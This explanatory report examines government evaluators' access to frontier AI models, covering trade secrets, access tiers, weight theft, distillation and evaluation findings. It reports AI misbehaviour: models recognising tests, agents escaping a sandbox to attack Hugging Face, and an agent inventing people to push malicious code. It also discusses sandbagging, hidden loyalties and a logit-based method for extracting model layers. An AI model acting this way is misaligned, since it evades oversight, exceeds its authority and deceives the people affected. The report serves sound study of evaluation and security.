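# Government Evaluators' Access to Frontier AI Models: Trade Secrets, Competition and National Security

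## What is government access to a frontier model, and why is it disputed?

Government access to a frontier model is an arrangement under which a public body tests one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, on terms that ordinary customers do not get. The testers focus on whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon, and on how easily a user can get round the safeguards that should prevent it. Governments prefer to test before release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, because the developer can then still change the model or hold it back. They also test models after release.

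In the United States and the United Kingdom, government access rests on agreements that developers sign voluntarily. CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, bringing the total to five large American developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

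Access is disputed because developers hold these models as trade secrets, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A thorough tester wants to see the information the developer keeps secret. Some of it would also be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it, so the government has its own reasons to worry about who sees it, including government staff.

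### Who does the testing

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST, the federal standards institute that houses it. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older initials still appear even on NIST's own pages. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The office is small, with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader as of November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). No one in the federal government or at the AI companies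 is legally required to heed its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* focuses on this weakness.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests by agreement with developers and lacks regulatory powers. Its funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It is the only regulator of the four, with legal powers over the companies whose models it examines.

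The fourth body, the US National Security Agency (NSA), is an intelligence service. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final determination.

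Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models, and most research on access concerns outside testers in general. Much of it applies to public bodies too, because the testing techniques and the information that could leak are the same.

### What a developer holds

What a customer meets in a chat window is the front of a larger stock of secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed what a tester might ask to see and what a leak could cost, and much of this list draws on their survey:

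- Weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model, with the developer's filters gone and nobody watching.
- Training code and data. Together they are the recipe, and a competitor who learned how the developer selects its data and trains for safety could reproduce both.
- Hidden reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. A rival could train its own model on them, which is a form of distillation.
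- System prompts, the standing instructions that come ahead of every conversation. They reveal how the developer has set up its product, and they show an attacker which rules to work around.
- Safety filters, separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Anyone who knows their thresholds and blind spots has a head start on getting past them.
- Internal test results. The transcripts can contain hazardous material in their own right, for example about particular pathogens, next to a record of which safeguards failed.

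*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds internal tools and detailed security documents. It also points out that even a model's outputs can be sensitive in a field like nuclear technology.

A leak does much more harm with some of these assets than with others. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and retrain a filter whose weak points have become known, but it cannot recall copied weights.

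### How deep the access goes

Researchers classify access by how much of a model's internals the tester can reach. Their terms come from software testing, and later work on AI builds on the form given to them in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can't see its internal workings. An evaluator might give the model a piece of software with a known flaw, ask for a working attack, repeat the request a hundred times and count the successes.

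Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens in a particular dangerous answer to get the chance that the model would write exactly that answer, even if it might turn up only once in many thousands of tries.

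With white-box access, an evaluator can read and change the model's internal states while it runs. For example, the evaluator could find the internal pattern that accompanies refusals, suppress it, and see what the model does without it. The evaluator can also retrain the model freely and use gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output.

White-box access, as Casper and colleagues strictly define it, includes the ability to copy a model's weights. But they also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any process on the model through an interface that prevents copying, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Most serious proposals for deep government access involve something like this, which considerably weakens the claim that deep access means handing over the model.

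Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means further training on examples the tester chooses, as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning in the grey-box tier and keep the white-box tier for testers who can also redefine what the training rewards. So a statement that an agency "had grey-box access" conveys little unless the reader knows what its staff could do. Access also varies in the information and time that testers get. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for documents, code and data about how the developer built the model, and Charnock and colleagues treat the length of the test as a separate dimension.

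The depth of access is also a poor guide to its danger. Developers frequently supply CAISI with reduced-safeguard models, whose refusals or filters have been weakened or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do when it declines to answer. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, using such a model counts as black-box access, the shallowest tier, since the tester still only types prompts and reads responses. Yet this is the version a criminal would most want, and they note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help carry out a cyberattack. Token probabilities from a fully guarded model count as deeper access, but the main risk is commercial, because a skilled analyst can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

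### Claude Mythos Preview

Government access to frontier models was a specialist subject until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it declined to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could find and fix such flaws in their own systems first.

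A company that says its own product is too dangerous to sell invites some suspicion. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion "fear-based marketing". A government evaluator could check the company's claim, but outsiders could not because they could not use the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first gave the model "capture-the-flag" exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take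 a person about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

That supports the core of Anthropic's claim, within limits that UK AISI described. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could take over small, weakly defended company networks, but they would not say whether it could beat a well-defended one. Still, the public learned more from this test than it could have from Anthropic and its rivals exchanging remarks.

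### Three interests

Developers want to keep their models secret, and every tester learns something about them. Charnock and colleagues accept that deep access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, but they consider a leak unlikely and think that developers can manage the risk with non-disclosure agreements, logs of what each tester did, and testing on the developer's own servers. They base this view mostly on how auditors work in other industries. A developer may fairly answer that a model could lose its whole value if someone copied it, while a bank's accounts would not.

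Testing can also distort competition, even if nothing leaks. An evaluator who examines several rivals may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, a worry that Brundage and colleagues share. The government also favours American companies. Alongside its testing work, NIST gives CAISI the job of assessing foreign systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is an ordinary task for a commerce department, but a foreign developer might hesitate before opening its model to such an office. Early access is also commercially valuable. A software company that can search its products for flaws with Mythos Preview can fix them before competitors without access, so anyone who influences which companies get access also influences the market.

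National security is the interest that governments invoke most, and it pulls in both directions.

The argument for access is that a state cannot prepare its hospitals, banks and power grids for attacks whose strength it does not know, and that it would be unwise to take the developer's word for it. Anthropic itself wrote that governments have an essential role in assessing the national security risks of AI models. The state may also want to use the models itself. The NSA was among roughly 50 organisations with access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. This makes the agency a user of such models as well as their assessor, and the two roles may sometimes call for different decisions. The argument for access also assumes that findings reach the people who decide. When the Trump administration put export controls on Mythos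 and on Fable, another Anthropic model, CAISI had apparently run its own tests only days before, and Transformer judged that they had little influence on the outcome.

One argument against access is that each added copy or user creates another way for the model to be leaked or stolen. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's account, wrote that one of them was an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location with the help of information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said only that it was investigating. The intruders used the model, but nothing in the report suggests that they copied the weights. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably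 had access across the participating companies and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also assumed that China already had access, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had got in.

At the end of April, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to 120 companies, AFP reported in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). It is hard to tell from outside how much of this opposition was about security. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had as much computing power as its competitors, The Decoder reported. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The two sides had only just begun to resolve a dispute over the company's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software. Anthropic nevertheless later extended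 the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page on a successor model.

Lindner's reasoning also applies to government testers, though the factors weigh differently. An evaluation team is tiny compared with the combined staff of 40 companies, so giving it a dangerous model should be safer. But the team often works with the version that has reduced safeguards, and CAISI lets evaluators from across the government take part.

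## What can evaluators find with deeper access that an ordinary API hides?

When evaluators test a model through an ordinary API, the interface through which customers' software sends it requests, the developer's filters are running. If the model fails to produce something dangerous, evaluators can't tell whether it lacked the ability or a filter stopped it. The developer also caps the number of requests, which can leave too few results to support a conclusion. Evaluators who must wait for the public API can find a danger only once the model is on sale.

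Charnock and colleagues classify the access that developers could offer instead of an ordinary API along three axes: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the test lasts.

### What a developer can offer

Black-box access can already go well beyond what customers get. Besides a model with reduced safeguards, the developer can supply copies saved at various points in training, which let the tester see when an ability appeared. Reasoning traces help the tester tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. If the tester can also switch the filters off and on, they can measure the model by itself and then the protection the filters add.

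Grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. This can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if misused. Testers can also change how the model picks each token and read token probabilities. The probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer runs, but they reveal some of the developer's secrets. Testers can also see the filters' decision on each request, which shows whether a filter or the model itself blocked it.

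With white-box access, the tester can examine the filters directly instead of guessing at their weak points from blocked requests. The tester can also search the model's internal states for signs of lying or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

Information about the model helps testers decide where to look. A list of the hazardous topics in the training data suggests which abilities the model may have picked up. The system prompt can show that a model that seemed to lack knowledge of a subject had only been instructed not to discuss it. Details of the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through long tasks, matter because better scaffolding can raise performance a lot without any change to the model. Outsiders can also check their findings against the developer's internal results, though developers may share little. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR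 a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Full transcripts would show more, including whether the company had tested the model only with its safeguards on.

Time limits how much testers can do with deeper access. In one to three weeks, a team can run its existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it rarely has time to design new tests or repeat those that broke.

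Charnock and colleagues combine the axes into three access levels, each including the one below it. The table's figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reduced-safeguard versions and reasoning traces | Hazardous topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
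| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full use of internal states and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, scaffolding design, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

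Developers don't have to offer the same level of every kind of access, but one kind often can't adequately replace another. For example, a tester limited to prompts would struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, even with the full training data and documentation.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer has not released. The evidence for the deepest access therefore comes from open models, most of them much weaker than the models that worry governments.

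### How much difference depth makes

Developers have long argued that outsiders can audit a model without looking inside it. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quoted this claim in 2024, called it unsubstantiated and argued against it.

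Casper and colleagues' central point is that a tester who can only send queries can show that a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that none exists. Their example is a model that may flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box tester can only collect conversations in which this didn't happen. A white-box tester could check whether the model's internal states differ at all between users who call themselves conservative and those who call themselves liberal. If they didn't, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. Casper and colleagues admitted that the tools for such checks were still imperfect.

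In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much more evaluators can find with deeper access than with prompts alone. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from which eight methods were supposed to have removed hazardous biological knowledge, and tried to recover that knowledge either with prompts or by altering the model's weights or internal states.

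The most successful method for removing knowledge from the model cut its score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box evaluator would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model raised the score to 66%.

Brief further training did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 model versions, and at least as well as a private attack method supplied by UK AISI on 60. These results come from one family of small models, and customers of a closed model usually can't retrain it as they please. The results matter most if the weights leak or the developer sells fine-tuning. But Che and colleagues also suggest using such tests as a cautious estimate of what prompts nobody has invented yet might achieve.

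*White-box* tests have also found hidden problems outside biology. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a bias test that works on a model's internal states. The test often found substantial bias where a prompt-based test found little.

But deeper access helps much more with some questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a neural network it could train to analyse the results.

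More queries and a larger network helped the auditor a lot in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, but access to the model's internals hardly helped. That difference is in the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from them.

An auditor needed to see more than a model's final answers to detect when a dishonest developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. From those answers alone, the auditor could do no better than guess, however many it collected. Its score rose to about 0.7 on average when it could see all the model's internals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A government would face a similar problem if it suspected a developer of showing it a less dangerous model than the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would rule out serious deception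 by a developer, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

The third audit tried to detect lies told by four open language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the auditor scored 0.90 on the same scale. With only 100 transcripts and the internal states from a single layer, it scored 0.92. Further layers added almost nothing, which suggests that a developer might satisfy some auditors by sharing only a small part of a model's internals. But the detectors did worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. The average score of the best-equipped ones fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and access to more of the internals sometimes made detection less accurate.

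The best evidence for black-box testing comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. No white-box tool did as well as the best black-box ones, and one white-box tool cut the success rate to 22.3%.

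This result counts against the idea that deeper access is always better, but it doesn't show that an ordinary API is enough. The most successful tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and made the tested model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a standard chat interface doesn't allow. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence that its tools produced, so a more skilled investigator might learn more from the white-box tools. In an earlier auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, and a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game can't show which mattered.

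### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

Most of these experiments involved small models or flaws the researchers had planted. The public evidence on real products comes mainly from the companies that make them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work they found a way round those protections, and their attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the product's design,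 but the team attacked the released version. The discovery seems to have depended more on skill and persistence than on any access to the model's internals.

From May 2025, UK AISI used deeper access to test the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, reduced-safeguard models, internal policy documents and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor users. It also turned off individual protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could examine one part at a time.

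UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing faults in the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked generally, and its attempts set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

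Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, but one attack exposed a problem broad enough that the company restructured the safeguards instead of fixing the single weakness. Anthropic credits several kinds of access for these findings: versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before, and the filters' live scores. The company was also in touch with the testers daily during critical phases.

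NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI identified security issues at both companies but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. The companies chose what to publish, and neither describes having an equally skilled team try the same thing through an ordinary API, which would isolate the value of access. OpenAI does say that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to discover without UK AISI's access and expertise. So the access helped, but those failures were less urgent than they might sound because malicious users would have had more trouble finding them.

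### Rare failures and short tests

A tester with limited time may miss a failure that any customer could eventually run into. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, on average. The chance that a single run passes without incident is 0.999. For *n* independent runs it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

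If a model fails in a particular way once in every 1,000 runs on average, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once and a 37% chance of reporting a clean result. Raising the chance of seeing it to 95% takes about 3,000 runs. If customers used the model a million times a day under the same conditions, the failure would occur about 1,000 times a day.

Three thousand short questions take little time or computing power, but if each run is an hour-long cyber exercise, a team must keep about 18 going at once, day and night, to finish within a week. A cap on requests or a small computing budget can therefore determine what an evaluation finds. Token probabilities can reduce the number of runs needed when the dangerous output is one specific text, but they help less when the failure could take thousands of forms.

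The calculation also holds only if the test resembles real use. Extra runs won't reveal a failure if it depends on an input that nobody tries, or if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Charnock and colleagues and Dataconomy (2025). Repeating the same tests for another month would not have removed that doubt, though the extra time might have let Apollo build more realistic ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer's own transcripts could also help evaluators tell good behaviour from behaviour caused by awareness of the test.

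Even after a serious incident, outsiders had little time to investigate. When OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

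Longer tests require the developer to assign staff and may delay a release. The findings can also be less relevant to the released model, because a developer that keeps working on it for a month may release something rather different from what the evaluators saw.

### Is a reduced-safeguard model enough?

A developer could reply that governments mainly want to know whether a model can help someone attack a network or build a weapon, and that they can find out by prompting a version with reduced safeguards. The record largely supports this for cyberattacks. UK AISI got its published results on Claude Mythos Preview by watching what the model did on a simulated network.

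In a later evaluation, which OpenAI says began on 25 July 2026, UK AISI turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and enabled internet access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of the actions involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent wrote malicious code for a genuine open-source project, then made up several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI said the set-up did not reflect commercial use.

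The testers could see this without access to the model's internals, but they needed enough runs. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had a 43% chance of never seeing it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses another advantage of black-box results, which is that they record what the system actually does. A suspicious pattern in a model's internals may never affect its behaviour. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

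Some national security evaluations need more than a model without safeguards. Evaluators can't use such a model to measure how well the safeguards work, so UK AISI used the filters themselves and the documents behind them. Prompting is also an unreliable way to find sandbagging or a hidden loyalty. Experiments by Che and colleagues showed that removing a model's refusals does not restore knowledge that its developer tried to delete.

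How much deeper access matters depends on the attacker. A criminal with a subscription can only send prompts, so a tester who sends enough of them can find much of what the criminal could. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could retrain the model, and an evaluator must be able to retrain it too to learn what the service would gain. This requires fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2 and which evaluators can do on the developer's own servers.

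## What can a developer lose by opening a model to evaluators?

There is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model, or a developer's trade secrets, through a government evaluator. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways this could happen but cite no case. Evaluations did cause another kind of harm in 2026, when models under test attacked computers belonging to people uninvolved in the test.

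The absence of known thefts deserves only moderate weight, because neither a spy nor an embarrassed developer has much reason to announce one. The record also comes almost entirely from tests that did not include white-box access. For most of the losses that developers fear, better evidence comes from customers, suppliers and staff.

| What the developer could lose | Access that exposes it | What the public record contains |
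|---|---|---|
| The weights | A copy of the files, or white-box access with no limit on what leaves the server | No theft through an evaluator |
| Details of the architecture | Token probabilities | Researchers recovered some through public APIs |
| The model's abilities, through distillation | Ordinary outputs, though reasoning traces help | Large campaigns by outside companies, according to US agencies |
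| Know-how about training and design | Documents and conversations | One developer's employee charged over a listening device |
| Weak points of the safeguards | Prompts, with filter scores and documents as a short cut | No leak through an evaluator |
| Control over who uses a dangerous model | Prompts | One intrusion through a supplier, none through an evaluator |
| Reputation and money, if a tested model attacks outsiders | Prompts, tools and an internet connection | Five incidents in 2026 involving outside evaluators or their test environments |

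### Theft of the weights

Stealing a model's weights normally requires access to the files that contain them. Evaluators do not need that access to send prompts to the developer's servers or to fine-tune the model through an interface that prevents copying. Giving evaluators a copy of the weights, for instance so that an agency can run the model on its own network, creates a direct risk of theft. The agency's security then matters as much as the developer's, because a thief can target whichever is weaker.

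The usual yardstick for that security comes from RAND, an American research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, worked out how attackers of different strengths might steal a model. They found 38 distinct methods of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They then defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

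- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations, mainly those of states.
- SL5: the same organisations when they make this theft a top priority.

A developer that falls short of SL3 has some reason to worry about evaluators who have accounts on its systems, since they are a kind of insider. Its own staff are a bigger concern because there are far more of them and they often have more access to the files.

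Outsiders do not know which level each developer reaches. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the companies do not state it publicly, and that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the scheme from weights to know-how, is only slightly more informative. It says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures its lower levels call for.

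Anthropic authorised Cathedral, an American security start-up, to try to break into its systems. Cathedral took less than 12 hours to reach some of the company's internal data through business software that Anthropic buys from others. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, relaying The Washington Post's account, lists meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages about advanced models among the data. Anthropic said the break-in reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and it closed the routes Cathedral had used. Its representative added that Cathedral had first spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's own software.

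Nothing in that account suggests that Cathedral got near the weights, but it does suggest that a company may guard its weights well and its conversations about them badly. A government evaluator that doesn't hold the weights can't lose them, but its meetings, inboxes and bought-in software could still expose confidential conversations.

### Architecture from token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal part of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using the kind of access that paying customers had.

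In its last step, a language model holds a list of *d* numbers, its internal state *h*, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W h.

The list of scores *z* may have 100,000 entries, but it depends on only *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. If *d* is 2,048 and an attacker collects the scores for many different prompts, the first 2,048 lists can be independent of one another, but every later list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can therefore find *d* by counting the independent lists. Developers often keep the width secret because knowing it helps a competitor estimate the model's size and running cost.

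Customers could not see the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the few likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the scores of as many as 300 tokens. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the visible group. If the attacker adds the same bias *B* to token *i* and to a reference token *r*, the API returns

zᵢ + B − L and zᵣ + B − L,

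where *L* is a normalising term that is the same for both. Subtracting one from the other cancels *B* and *L* and leaves zᵢ − zᵣ. By repeating this through the vocabulary, the attacker rebuilds the whole list of scores, up to a constant that doesn't matter.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

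That leaks a trade secret, but a small one, because one layer is a tiny part of a model and cannot run on its own. Any paying customer could also obtain the layer, so a developer that once sold such access to the public has a weak case for refusing it to a government on these grounds. Its case is better if it has since withdrawn the feature from customers.

White-box access would in principle let a tester use the same algebra to recover more of a model's weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, and a tester who can read a matrix's inputs and outputs can solve for the matrix, given enough examples. But a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million weights, and solving for it takes at least 100 million output numbers. To rebuild a whole model this way, a tester would have to copy out about as much data as the weights contain. A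 developer that monitors how much data leaves its servers should notice a transfer that large.

### Distillation and know-how

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its internals, by collecting a large number of the model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cyber defence agency) said that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

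Developers had taken similar complaints to the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that foreign companies also buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. Developers can't stop this by blocking suspicious customers. China rejects the accusations, and the public has little evidence beyond the word of the agencies and the developers. Developers also routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models.

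All these accounts concern outside companies, not evaluators. An evaluation team would be a poor source for such a campaign because it collects relatively few transcripts, mostly about hacking and pathogens, while a rival wants answers on everything that customers pay for.

Reasoning traces are the exception. Developers hide them from customers but often show them to evaluators, and an imitator can learn from a trace how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Even a modest number of traces could be useful to a competitor. Customers may still be able to exploit hidden traces, though. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another,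 which could make distillation cheaper.

Know-how is harder to guard than files. RAND calls the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better "algorithmic insights" and identified 44 ways to steal them. Some insights are so compact that a thief could learn them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

A developer can log every file that evaluators open, but not what they remember when they go on to test a rival's model. This matters most at the higher access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, where evaluators receive a lot of information about a model.

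The known attempts so far to obtain developers' know-how have involved their own staff. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI has trained employees to recognise a spy who befriends them at a playground. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations using a device hidden behind a conference-room television. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and stressed that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign state.

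### Weak points in the safeguards

Evaluators produce some of the most sensitive information themselves. When they find a way around a model's safeguards, their results include instructions for doing it. Each vulnerability report that UK AISI sent to OpenAI in 2025 would have been useful to an attacker until OpenAI dealt with the vulnerability.

An evaluator or a patient customer can find such a weakness with prompts alone. Deeper access mostly makes the search faster. Charnock and colleagues single out fine-tuning and access to the safety filters, because these reveal what harmful abilities the model has, how to bypass its protections and where the filters fail. An outsider who stole the evaluator's report would skip months of trial and error.

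How long the report stays dangerous depends on the fault. OpenAI quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent, after which the details of CAISI's attack were of little use against that product. A fault in the basic design takes longer to repair, and other developers may have made the same mistake. Until it is repaired, anyone who breaks into the evaluator's email could find the report and exploit the fault.

There is no public case of such a report leaking from a government evaluator, or of an evaluator using one in an attack. A milder and more likely harm, which Charnock and colleagues mention, is embarrassment when worrying behaviour becomes public. A developer may understandably dislike that, but a government that agreed to prevent it would give up one of the main benefits of outside testing.

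### Misuse of a restricted model

A dishonest evaluator could ask a model with reduced safeguards to write an attack, or lend the account to someone who would. These requests might look much like the evaluator's normal work, which can include asking for working exploits.

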